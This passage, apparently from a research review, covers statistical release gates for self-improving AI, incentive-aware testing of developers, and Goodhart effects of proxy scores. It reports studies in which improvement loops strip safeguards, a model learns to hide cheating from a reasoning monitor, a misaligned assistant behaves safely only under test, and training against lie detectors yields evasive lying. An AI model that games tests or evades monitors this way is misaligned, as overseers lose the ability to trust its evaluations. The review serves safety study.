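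Scrivens's result therefore applies to gates with a fixed amount of evidence per candidate. It hardly restricts a developer who can run somewhat larger tests as the series goes on, or one who will stop after 20 versions. More data can't help if the safe candidates are barely safer than the unsafe ones, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference. Some overlap also doesn't come from sampling noise. Scrivens reports distances of only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations for the features of three real systems. At those distances, the million-attempt ceiling is below two.

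A sound proof avoids the trade-off because it never passes an unsafe candidate. Scrivens's example starts from a safe model with a known margin m. If moving the model's parameters by one unit can use up at most L of that margin, every change smaller than m/L is safe. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this check passed 35% of the safe changes to an add-on with 147,456 parameters. But L was only an estimate in that test, and Scrivens has an unconditional proof only for add-ons of up to 17,408 parameters.

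*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) uses another kind of proof. At every release, a program checks all 291 reachable states of a simplified model of the software to confirm that an agent cannot act without a permission token. To test that the checker catches errors, Soni also runs it on deliberately broken models, and it finds the missing permission check in four steps. The proof covers only the simplified model, so Soni replays execution traces through it to look for differences from the real code.

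### A gate that admits nothing

The choice of bound can determine whether a system learns at all. Ma and Wu simulated a robot that learned ten pushing tasks in sequence. Each new policy had to do better on the current task without losing more than 5 percentage points on earlier ones. They tested several gates on the same 256 proposed updates, using the same number of test episodes for each gate.

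| Gate | Updates admitted with 2,000 episodes | Updates admitted with 20,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0% | 0% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0% | 76% |
| Paired binomial | 31.6% | 89% |

No gate admitted an update that broke the rules. The Hoeffding gate failed because its margin depends only on the range of possible scores. Even if the old and new policies behave identically in every episode, it needs 4,229 pairs of episodes per task to rule out a loss of 5 points on a first attempt with three comparisons. The paired binomial gate counts how often one policy succeeds where the other fails, and with no such disagreements it needs only 117 pairs. By the eighth attempt, with ten comparisons, the Hoeffding gate needs 8,519 pairs and the binomial gate needs 222. The difference is due entirely to the Hoeffding gate's more conservative margin.

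When the gates also determined what the robot learned next, the paired gate still missed 60% of the rounds in which a good update was available, and the robot finished with a success rate of 60%. Without any gate, a training method that kept replaying examples of the old tasks reached 100%. About 6% of its updates broke the rules, but only because they improved too little on the new task, not because they damaged old skills. Plain fine-tuning without a gate reached only 28%. In this simple simulator, a better way of producing updates helped more than a better test of them. Ma and Wu designed the tasks so that updates rarely disturb old skills, which favours both the replay method and the paired gate.

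### Changes that alter the next test

Sengupta's gate for coding agents runs the old and new harness on the same tasks and accepts the new one if a confidence sequence rules out a loss above a small tolerance. The first of two dangers Sengupta names is that the agent proposes its own changes and may learn to exploit whatever statistical slack the gate leaves. Wu and colleagues' theorem covers this danger if each test is valid, since no choice of proposals can raise the total above δ. The agent can still exploit the tolerated loss, which it can use up again with every accepted change, and any assumption of the bound that fails for a particular proposal.

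The second danger is harder to deal with. An accepted change alters what the agent does, and so alters the tasks and situations it later faces, both in use and in testing. Suppose a new harness solves more of the current tasks by leaving temporary files behind, and the files make later tasks harder. A test on fresh current tasks would measure the improvement correctly but miss the damage.

Sengupta subtracts a penalty from the measured improvement. The penalty is the distance between the old and new score distributions, multiplied by a sensitivity ε. The correction works only if someone knows a bound on ε, and Sengupta acknowledges that the safety of the whole combination is unproved. On 52 software-repair tasks, the full system solved four or five more than a control version with two strong models, but Sengupta had left this gate out of the live runs because it took too long, so the results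 don't settle whether the combination is safe.

### Safeguards that disappear without a trace

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) shows how a gate can work correctly at every step and still leave a system much less safe. The paper studies harnesses with several overlapping safeguards. In one environment, an assistant's notes contained another user's password, and four written rules each helped to stop the assistant from using it. With the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of two of these rules was enough on its own. Deleting one while the other remained caused new harm in 1.6% of the tasks designed to tempt the assistant, compared with 42% for deletions that left the harness unprotected.

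So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops under ten different gate rules. In most of them, each round proposed deleting one safeguard, and the gate decided whether to allow it. The table shows the results of four rules in the password environment, with six loops per rule. The last column is the rate of password misuse when So and colleagues moved the final harness to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B.

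| The gate accepts a change if | Loops that ended unprotected | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| it solves more tasks in the batch | 5 of 6 | 48% |
| it solves more tasks, and 120 harm tests show no new harm | 0 of 6 | 21% |
| it solves more tasks, and the harness stays safe when any one safeguard is removed | 0 of 6 | 4% |
| a significance test confirms that it solves more tasks | 0 of 6 | 0.4% |

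The 120 harm tests kept every harness safe for the model in use, but they couldn't detect the loss of a backup. The weaker model relied mainly on one rule, and where that rule was missing, nothing else stopped it.

The significance test did best here because none of the safeguards had much effect on the number of tasks solved, so deleting one produced no real gain for the test to detect. It offered much less protection where safeguards reduced the number of tasks solved. Across all the loops with planted deletions, it accepted only 9 of 292 deletions with little or no real benefit, but 46 of 92 that clearly helped the agent solve more tasks. The gate's criterion was task success, which those 46 deletions really did improve, so they were not false passes.

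For the same reason, a larger test can make an agent more likely to lose a safeguard. In a second environment, an agent had to ask a file's owner before deleting anything, and the owner sometimes didn't reply. When this safeguard made the agent fail about 15% of its ordinary tasks, all six loops with 20 test tasks per round kept their protection, while all six with 40 lost it, because 40 tasks were enough to show that deleting the safeguard helped.

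So and colleagues also found two design changes that help. One keeps the safety text out of the agent's reach. The other, the third rule in the table, tests the harness with each safeguard removed in turn. Neither is a complete fix. In runs with GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer, all three final harnesses kept every password rule word for word, but two had gained an instruction elsewhere to log in with the stored passwords. The main model still followed the rules, but the weaker model misused passwords in 2 and 5 of 40 runs.

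These experiments show how gates respond to pressure, but they don't measure how often agents lose safeguards in practice. In 393 of the 411 loops, So and colleagues planted the deletions. The damage appeared mainly with weak models, and with two stronger models misuse rose by only about 2.5 percentage points.

### What it costs to certify every round

The cost of testing every round depends largely on what the gate guarantees.

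Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, save money by collecting only some of the scores. They tested their gate, BranchCert, on a language model that rewrote its own instructions. Each round compared eight candidates with the current version on 3,000 tasks, so a full round had 27,000 scores. BranchCert reads the tasks in random order, uses each score of the current version for all eight comparisons, and stops once confidence sequences settle the result. It also predicts scores from earlier rounds and tests only for departures from the prediction, so a bad prediction means collecting more scores but can't invalidate the result. On average, BranchCert needed 19.4% of the scores, compared with 39.9% for a method that assumed the worst about every unread score. It gave no wrong results in 384 replays, with error levels that shrank as 1/k².

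Gates that used far fewer scores did badly. A gate that compared each candidate with the current version on three maths tasks and a few control tasks used less than 1% of the scores and accepted an unqualified candidate in 58% of replays. With 10 or 30 tasks, it did so in more than 75%. With only three tasks, ties are common and block acceptance, which probably explains why the smallest sample accepted unqualified candidates least often. In 41 of the 48 rounds, no candidate was good enough, so nearly every acceptance in those rounds was a mistake.

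Wang and colleagues then gave each gate the same total budget. BranchCert completed 12 rounds within that budget and ended with 92.4% accuracy on maths problems. The gate that scored every candidate on every task completed only four rounds and reached 86.5%, and the three-task gate ended at 80.3%, slightly below its starting accuracy. These are averages over three runs. BranchCert's guarantee covers only the 3,000 tasks in the table, but the final instructions from the six recorded series also gained an average of 4.9 percentage points on new maths problems.

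Lonkar's design requires far more, because every candidate needs one fresh sample for the test and another to check the automatic grader against a trusted procedure, such as human judgement. The grader's error can span twice the range of the score difference, so by Hoeffding's inequality the second sample must be four times as large to give an equally narrow margin. With human judges, this could mean thousands of judgements for each proposed change. Lonkar tested the method only in a statistical simulation, without a real agent.

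*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) makes testing less demanding by guaranteeing less. Its gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad changes among those it accepts, rather than the chance of ever accepting a bad change. This share is close to what a laboratory wants to know when it asks how many of its released models are unsafe. The gate can also become less strict after each acceptance. If a 10% limit is split evenly across 20 planned rounds, the error level starts at 0.5% and reaches 5% after nine acceptances.

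Across three benchmarks and two language models, 2.78% of the changes that TRUST accepted made the agent worse, compared with 45.59% for a gate that kept every apparent improvement. TRUST also reached higher final scores than the stricter statistical gates tested. Its guarantee depends on the correction for reusing the same pool of test tasks being large enough, which Gao and colleagues assume. The guarantee also counts all bad changes equally, however harmful. Allowing 5% of accepted changes to be bad may be acceptable for prompt edits that a developer can undo, but not for changes where a single mistake could cause irreversible harm.

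## Developers who decide whether to submit

The gates described so far test a fixed set of candidates. In practice, developers choose which candidates to submit, and they usually know more about them than the tester does. The mix of candidates therefore depends on what developers can expect to gain by submitting, and so does the share of passing candidates that are unsafe.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models the decision to submit as a game between a regulator and a developer, with drug approval as the main example. The regulator (the "principal") announces a test. The developer (the "agent") knows how good the product is, decides whether to pay for a trial, and may sell the product if it passes.

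### The cost-to-reward rule

In the paper's opening example, a trial costs $10 million, and a useless drug passes 5% of the time while an effective one passes 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect only $5 million from a trial, so it doesn't submit, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company can expect $50 million, so it submits. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs are then useless. The test still passes 5% of useless drugs, but the larger reward has changed which companies submit.

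A risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about its average profit, gains by submitting a product it knows to be bad whenever

(error level) × (reward) > (cost of the trial)

The regulator removes this incentive by setting the error level below cost divided by reward, here 1%. The clean-record test with a 1% limit on failures then requires 459 clean trials instead of 299. In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024) trace the rule to a 2016 paper by Aleksey Tetenov.

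The rule can also justify a looser test. If approval is worth only five times the cost of the trial, the cutoff is 20%, and tightening the test to 5% rejects effective drugs without adding any deterrence. But a 20% error level protects only against companies that know their product is bad, because a bad product that a company submits in good faith would still pass one time in five.

### Rewards that grow with the evidence

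To use the cutoff, the regulator has to know what approval is worth. Bates and colleagues avoid this requirement by using the trial result to set a cap on the developer's profit, instead of simply approving or rejecting the product. A developer with a bad product can't profit on average if the average cap for bad products is no higher than the cost of the trial. Dividing such a cap by the cost of the trial gives an e-value, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is bad.

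The bettor's wealth in the early-stopping test is an e-value. If the whole test costs $10 million and the developer's profit is capped at $10 million times the wealth, 332 clean trials allow a profit of $200 million and 509 allow $1 billion. For a model exactly at the 1% limit, the average wealth is 1, so the average cap only covers the cost of the test.

Bates and colleagues also show that if the regulator lets the developer pick any e-value, a developer with a good product does best with an all-or-nothing bet, which allows the full market reward if the evidence clears a threshold and nothing otherwise. The error level at that threshold is cost divided by reward. The developer therefore picks the right cutoff out of self-interest, and the regulator doesn't need to know the size of the market.

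Real trials run for months, and a developer who watches the results may stop when they happen to look good. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) requires that a bad product earn no more than the entry cost on average under any stopping rule. If the developer collects the reward at the end, this holds exactly when the reward divided by the cost is an e-process, a running score, such as the bettor's wealth, that is an e-value at every possible stopping point.

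Payments along the way are harder to design because the regulator can't take them back. One solution is to pay at milestones. The evidence for a bad product has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching level a, so a payment of r at that level costs at most r/a on average. With an entry cost of $10 million, the regulator could allow a profit of $2 million when the evidence reaches 2, another $4 million at 4 and another $64 million at 8. A bad product would earn at most 1 + 1 + 8 = $10 million on average. In this model the developer pays once to enter and nothing for further data. Bates and colleagues have a version in which the developer pays for each round, but the maximum number of rounds is fixed in advance.

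### Developers who are unsure or cautious

The cost-to-reward rule assumes that developers know whether their product is good. Most don't, and even a small chance that it is good can be enough to make them submit. In the earlier example of a $10 million trial and a $1 billion reward, suppose the error level is 0.5%, half the cutoff. A company that is 99% sure its drug is useless still passes about 1.3% of the time, because of the 1% chance that the drug works. Its expected reward is $13 million, which is more than the trial costs, so it submits.

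Shi and colleagues turn this reasoning around. A developer who submits must have had some confidence in the product, and this limits how many approvals can be bad. For risk-neutral developers and a fixed reward,

bad share of approvals ≤ δ × (reward − cost) / [cost × (1 − δ)]

At an error level of 0.5%, the limit is about 50%. To guarantee that at most 5% of approvals are bad, the regulator needs an error level of about 0.05%, a twentieth of the cost-to-reward cutoff. The formula holds regardless of how many good products exist. Shi and colleagues prove that a slightly tighter version, which uses the chance that a good product passes, can't be improved without information about that number.

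Another of their examples shows how suddenly the mix can worsen. A trial costs 10 and approval is worth 25. One developer in ten has a product with a 30% chance of being bad, and the rest have products with an 80% chance. At an error level of 30%, only the more confident developers submit, and about 16% of approvals are bad. If the reward rises from 25 to 27 while the test stays the same, the others submit too, and about 57% of approvals are bad.

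Risk-averse developers mind losses more than they value equal gains, so they need better odds before they submit. An error level that deters a risk-neutral developer from submitting a bad product also deters a risk-averse one. Shi and colleagues calculated the effect for drug companies that have $5 billion in wealth and pay $200 million for a trial. Approval is worth $800 million for a useless drug and $25 billion for an effective one. At an error level of 0.5%, the limit on the bad share is 39% for risk-neutral companies and 23% for highly risk-averse ones.

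At 5% the limits are 89% and 78%, so caution helps much less. A company certain that its drug is useless would not submit it, since it could expect to earn only $40 million from a $200 million trial. But a risk-neutral company that gives its drug a 0.7% chance of working would submit, because that chance adds $175 million to its expected earnings and brings them above the cost of the trial.

### What the drug figures show

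Bates and colleagues applied their rule to three simplified versions of the standards used by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The table gives the average profit from submitting a placebo when trials cost $50 million.

| Evidence required | Chance a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
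| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The usual two-trial standard deters bluffing except for the most profitable drugs. The loosest standard is rarely used, but the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without. Bates and colleagues assumed a low trial cost because a bluffing company would run a cheap trial. If a trial cost $200 million, the loosest standard would deter bluffing for rewards up to about $4 billion instead of $1 billion. The calculation also leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation, and insurers' refusal to pay for doubtful drugs, all of which discourage bluffing.

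*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) also lets the company choose the size of its trial, and it counts effective drugs that never reach the market as errors. Its model has a critical error level at which a drug exactly as good as existing treatments breaks even. Below this level, no drug worse than existing treatments enters, so making the test even stricter only keeps out good drugs. The best error level is therefore never below the critical one.

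They estimated costs and revenues from public sources:

| Drug type | Revenue if approved | Fixed cost, median (range) | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | $1.5–50 billion | $648 million ($150 million–1 billion) | about $130,000 |
| Heart disease | $1–10 billion, median $3.56 billion | $141 million ($74–183 million) | about $130,000 |
| Vaccines | $6.9–36.9 billion | $886 million ($100 million–1 billion) | $50,000 |

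Hossain and colleagues conclude that the usual 5% level is about right for a drug with median revenue in each group. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, the critical level is between 10% and 20%, so a 5% test may discourage developers from submitting effective drugs with modest sales.

The cost-to-reward rule applies here too. A drug that only matches existing treatments has a chance of passing equal to the error level, whatever the size of the trial, so the company would run the smallest trial allowed. The critical level is the cost of doing so divided by revenue. For the $5 billion cancer drug, the fixed cost alone gives 13%. But that fixed cost includes research and development, most of which a company has already paid for by the time it decides on a final trial. With only the $50 million trial cost that Bates and colleagues use, the critical level would be 1%.

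The match with 5% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the FDA normally expects two successful trials. A useless drug would pass both 0.0625% of the time, 80 times less often than it would pass a single 5% test. All these figures are calculated from costs and revenues and don't measure how companies responded when a standard changed.

Looser tests can produce confusing results for a regulator. In simulations by Hossain and colleagues, raising the error level sometimes increased the failure rate among effective products submitted, because the easier test attracted products only slightly better than the baseline, and these often fail. The overall share of effective products missed, whether they failed the test or were never submitted, still fell.

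### A choice of tests

A single test treats confident and doubtful developers alike. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) proposes a menu of tests, each with its own error level, entry fee and reward. If the regulator sets the terms well, developers reveal how confident they are by which test they choose.

The strict test in the table comes from one of their examples, and the lenient one follows from the same model. Approval is worth 100 in both. The strict test has an error level of 0.4% and a fee of 1.3, while the lenient test has an error level of 17.6% and a fee of 30.

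| Developer's own estimate that the product is bad | Average profit, strict test | Average profit, lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | −5.4 |
| 50% | +1.4 | +5.1 |

The doubtful developer takes the strict test, and the more confident one pays for the lenient test. In both groups, about 25% of approvals are bad, which was the regulator's target. A single strict test would also have met the target, but it passes only 5% of good products, compared with 53% for the lenient test.

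If the regulator controls the fees and the rewards, a menu of contracts can cost almost no more than a single contract. Where the market fixes the reward, as with drugs, the regulator can still vary the fee, for instance by requiring a down payment, but may be unable to separate the most confident developers. The regulator must also know how often a good product passes. Overconfident developers are another problem because they would buy a more lenient test than their products deserve.

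### When another attempt costs almost nothing

Drug companies pay millions for every trial, but an AI developer may pay very little to submit another version of a model, because it has already paid for training and an automated test needs mainly computing time. The drug models don't cover this case, so the figures here are inferred from the cost-to-reward rule.

Suppose an attempt costs $10,000, a pass is worth $1 billion and the testers draw fresh prompts each time. With the 299-trial test, a developer whose model is at the 1% limit needs about 20 attempts on average, which cost $200,000. A model that fails twice as often needs about 420 attempts, which cost $4.2 million, still far less than a pass is worth.

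The cost-to-reward cutoff is now 0.001%, which takes 1,146 clean trials. At that level, each attempt with an unsafe model at best breaks even on average, and repeating it doesn't help. This holds only if the developer pays for the whole test in advance. If it paid per prompt and stopped at the first failure, an attempt with a model at the limit would use about 100 prompts and cost less than $900, so submitting would be profitable again. If attempts are free, no error level above zero removes the incentive to submit. The regulator then has to limit the number of attempts or lower the error level with each one.

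A fee could replace the missing cost. To keep the 5% test, the regulator would have to charge $50 million per attempt, which would shut out a small developer whose safe model is worth $40 million. A $53 million deposit, refunded if the model passes, deters unsafe submissions just as well. If the small developer's model has a 0.1% failure rate, it passes the test 74% of the time, and the developer gains about $16 million on average, provided it can raise the deposit.

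Some of the other assumptions carry over better. AI developers usually know more about their models than a regulator does, and a false pass can hurt them too, through lawsuits and lost reputation. But developers may be as unsure as anyone about rare harms, which calls for the stricter levels of Shi and colleagues. Their analysis also assumes that good products earn at least as much as bad ones. An unsafe AI model could earn more than a safe one if safeguards make a model less useful and the harm falls on other people. The analysis also assumes that developers are neutral or averse to risk, but a company close to bankruptcy may prefer a long shot.

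Researchers have begun to apply these tools to AI. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that tests based on betting already underlie methods for auditing machine-learning models, language-model providers and AI agents. Chugg and colleagues cite work on contracts that protect customers from an AI provider who secretly switches them to a worse model.

Bates and colleagues also assume that no hidden action affects the trial result. But an AI model, unlike a drug, might change its behaviour during a trial. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and, if it never catches the assistant writing vulnerable code, uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant would prefer to write vulnerable code once deployed. If it writes secure code in all 1,000 tests, it is certain to pass, and neither a higher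 fee nor a stricter error level would stop it.

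## When the score stands in for the harm

A developer who wants a coding assistant to stop writing vulnerable code can't pay experts to inspect every program. It's cheaper to run an automatic scanner on a sample of programs and limit the share it flags. That share is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the harm the developer cares about. The developer can bound it as tightly as the budget allows, but the assistant will still pass if the scanner misses the vulnerabilities in its code.

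If h is the true harm and g is the score, then

h = g + (h − g)

and the test bounds only g. A developer who knew that the gap h − g was at most 0.02 for every possible candidate could tighten the limit on g by 0.02, and the certificate would then cover the harm too. Developers rarely know anything so strong. Usually they know only that score and harm went together in earlier models, and a search that aims at the score may produce models quite unlike those.

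### How selection pulls score and quality apart

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model answers a prompt in one of three ways. The score is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | Acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
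| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score looks excellent on the model's ordinary answers, where its correlation with acceptability is 0.88. But C, the worst answer, gets the highest score. Suppose the developer now draws several answers each time and returns the one with the highest score.

| Answers drawn | Average score | Average acceptability |
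|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Drawing four answers helps because it mostly replaces B with A. Drawing 100 usually turns up a C, which makes the result much worse than with no selection. With enough data, a test that required an average score of 0.63 would pass the version that draws 100 and reject the version that draws four, and neither verdict would be a statistical error.

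Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this rise and fall in language models in 2023. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly explains that a higher score reflects better answers early in training, but that the model later reaches unfamiliar outputs where superficial features mostly determine the score.

A flawed score doesn't always cause a decline. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a score wrong by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly. The damage comes when training favours the answers that the score overrates. In a production system Wahi describes, an automatic search revised the instructions for a language model that looked for defects. One revision raised the share of the model's explanations that satisfied an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary,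 but the model's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, compared selection by a proxy with selection by the real outcome. Each task was to find a short arithmetic program that gave the right outputs for eight inputs. One selector ran the programs and counted correct outputs. The other was a simple statistical model that predicted the result from the program's symbols, without running it. A single random program got about 8% of the outputs right. Choosing the best of 2,048 by running them raised this to 83%. With the statistical model, accuracy peaked at around 512 programs and fell to 10% at 2,048, although the predicted score kept rising.

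When Reddy and Karmakar selected by prediction from a much larger space of programs, results levelled off instead of declining. They also tested language models as judges of code, checking the judges' scores against real unit tests. A weak judge became less reliable as the number of candidates grew, while a stronger judge held up better. Prompting a model to deceive the judge did not raise the judge's scores. But picking from ordinary answers produced gaps of 0.53 between the judge's score and the real result, so a proxy can fail badly without any model trying to fool it.

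### When extreme errors are common

How badly selection goes wrong depends partly on how large the proxy's errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak failure, where optimizing the score further is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. They proved that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur, which is described by the tail of the error distribution.

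Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, and quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares two kinds of error. One has the same normal distribution as quality. The other follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks similar near the middle but has heavy tails, so it produces extreme values far more often.

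| Score of the selected answer | Expected quality, normal errors | Expected quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

If errors are normally distributed, a score of 10 most likely comes from 5 points of quality and 5 of error. If errors are heavy-tailed, an error of about 10 is far more likely than a quality of 5, so a very high score usually comes from a very large error.

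Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that a common safeguard doesn't solve this. Developers often penalize a model for moving away from its original version, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose that once in 100,000 responses, the model produces an answer whose score is a million too high. Its average score rises by 10, but with the heavy-tailed errors in the table, the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. By comparison, picking the best of four answers can give a divergence of up to 0.64, by a formula that Wahi quotes. The penalty therefore barely discourages rare, enormous errors. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, however, Kwa and colleagues proved that relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit.

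Whether the error is independent of quality matters as much as how heavy its tail is. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies errors that depend on quality. If both are normally distributed and quality varies more than the error does, selecting for high scores still raises quality. In a second case, the largest errors occur on the worst outputs, and selection drives quality towards its minimum. Average quality in that case is 1 before selection. Among outputs that score above 100, it drops to about 0.0001 if the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², and to about 0.000001 if that chance falls as 1/x³. The lighter tail lowers quality more at scores this high because, in this example, it ties large errors more closely to low quality.

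Evidence about real proxies is thin. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. A direct search for high-scoring text gained less than two points over the average and found only strings that a language model would almost never write. These results are reassuring about runaway scores, but they don't describe the errors, which Kwa and colleagues think probably aren't independent of quality.

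In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can't predict where optimization will turn harmful, because they would need a mathematical description of the true goal. They call for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose systems. They also regard harmful optimization as a plausible default, but this is a judgement, and the few measurements of reward models don't support it.

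A score with a fixed range, such as the share of programs that a scanner flags, can still fail even though it has no long tail. In the example with three answers, every score is within 0.28 of the answer's acceptability, but heavy selection still ends up choosing the worst answer.

### Discarding failures or training them away

Some proxies are detectors that pass or fail a whole model. A developer can train a model to satisfy the detector, or keep the detector out of training and discard any model that fails. Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that these two uses have very different results. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 overview of the debate, discusses his argument among others.

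Suppose one training idea in ten produces an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. A detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. It is also easy to fool, because for any misaligned model that fails, a small change to its parameters gives a misaligned model that passes.

| What the developer does with 100 ideas | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned share of passes |
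|---|---|---|---|
| Discards models that fail | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Trains every model until it passes | 10 | 90 | 10% |

Discarding models that fail doesn't change the detector's accuracy, because each new idea yields a model drawn from the same mix of aligned and misaligned models. About 18% of models pass, so the developer needs 5.6 training runs on average to get one that does. Training against the detector produces a pass every time, but it may only turn misaligned models that fail into misaligned models that pass.

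MacDermott compares this to a donor who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker and tests people by asking them to translate a sentence. If the donor stops strangers in the street, a person who succeeds probably speaks French. If the donor first puts up a poster with the question and the prize, people who don't speak French will look up the translation.

The 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule. MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% is less certain, because it depends on the path training takes. Real developers also use earlier results to decide what to try next, rather than trying ideas at random, and this gives the detector some influence over the search. MacDermott expects this to do much less damage than training directly against the detector.

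### What the 50% depends on

One objection is that ideas tend to fail together. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, in which case 20% of ideas work, or so hard that none do. On average, one idea in ten still works. If alignment is easy, 69% of passing models are aligned. If it is hard, none are, but a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass anyway. The overall chance of ending up with an aligned model is therefore about 35%. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, but one that passes on the eleventh, after ten failures, has only a 19% chance, because the failures are evidence that alignment is hard.

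The starting figures may also be far too generous. If only 1% of ideas work, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of passing models are aligned. If we used five detectors of this quality and their mistakes were independent, 24% of the models passing all five would be aligned. With ten, the figure would be 91%. Detectors that rely on similar signs would help much less.

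A reply to MacDermott puts the whole comparison in terms of odds:

(odds of alignment after a pass) = (odds before the test) × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio of pass rates is 9, which gives even odds after it. Training on the detector usually lowers the ratio, but it may also raise the odds before the test by producing aligned models more often. The last two rows of the table are invented cases in which that happens.

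| Use of the detector | Aligned before the test | Ratio of pass rates | Aligned after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept out of training | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Used in training, no improvement in alignment | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Used in training, some improvement | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| Used in training, large improvement | 60% | 1 | 60% |

Training on the detector gives better odds if it raises the odds of alignment by a larger factor than it lowers the ratio. In the last row, the detector no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones, but the developer is still better off than in the first row.

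Such an improvement is most plausible early in training, when a model can't yet fool the detector and its habits are still forming. The rest of the training objective also matters, because it may push a misaligned model away from a similar one that would pass. Some proxies make things worse. If developers reward a model for confessing few mistakes, a mostly aligned model that admits some may score lower than a misaligned one that denies everything.

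Cost also matters. In the reply's example, each training run costs $10 billion, so MacDermott's 5.6 runs would cost $56 billion. A developer who can afford only one run gets little from a detector that can only reject models. If the developer can afford several, the failures are most useful as evidence about which ideas to drop.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reaches a similar position. Alignment training already relies on proxies, mainly how good an answer looks to a human or AI judge, so developers have to choose which proxies to train on and which to save for evaluation. The overview also acknowledges the danger, citing an OpenAI experiment in which a model was penalized during training when a monitor found signs of cheating on coding tasks in its written reasoning. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning.

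### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when training on a lie detector produces honest models. Each of the roughly 65,000 examples in their dataset contains some facts given to an AI assistant, a question about them, a truthful answer, and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one, a company's finance chief asks about rumoured problems with an app. The app has recommended unsuitable content to children, but the deceptive answer denies that anything happened.

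The experiment imitates a company with few expert reviewers. Experts label 5% of the examples, and these labels are used to train a detector that looks for signs of lying in the internal activity of a language model with eight billion parameters. Cheaper reviewers, simulated by a formula, label the rest. They give an unflagged lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a flagged lie −1, so they choose an unflagged lie over the truth about 73% of the time. The trained model therefore does best by telling lies that the detector misses.

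Cundy and Gleave trained models on these labels with two common methods. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, a reward model trained on the labels scores them, and training reinforces the higher-scoring ones. In DPO, the model learns from the fixed pairs of answers without generating its own. A separate language model then judged how often the trained models lied.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
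|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly to more than 85% of the trained model's answers once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. A model that lied without regard to the detector would gain only if the detector caught fewer than a third of its lies, because the average reward for lying, 2 − 3 × (share caught), must exceed 1. The models turned deceptive at much higher catch rates, so they must have learned which lies would get through. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates.

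The results also depended on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which was fairly honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception under GRPO close to zero. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. At the weakest setting, the answers converged on a single formula, a note of caution followed by vague "initial reports". When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the penalty made much less difference.

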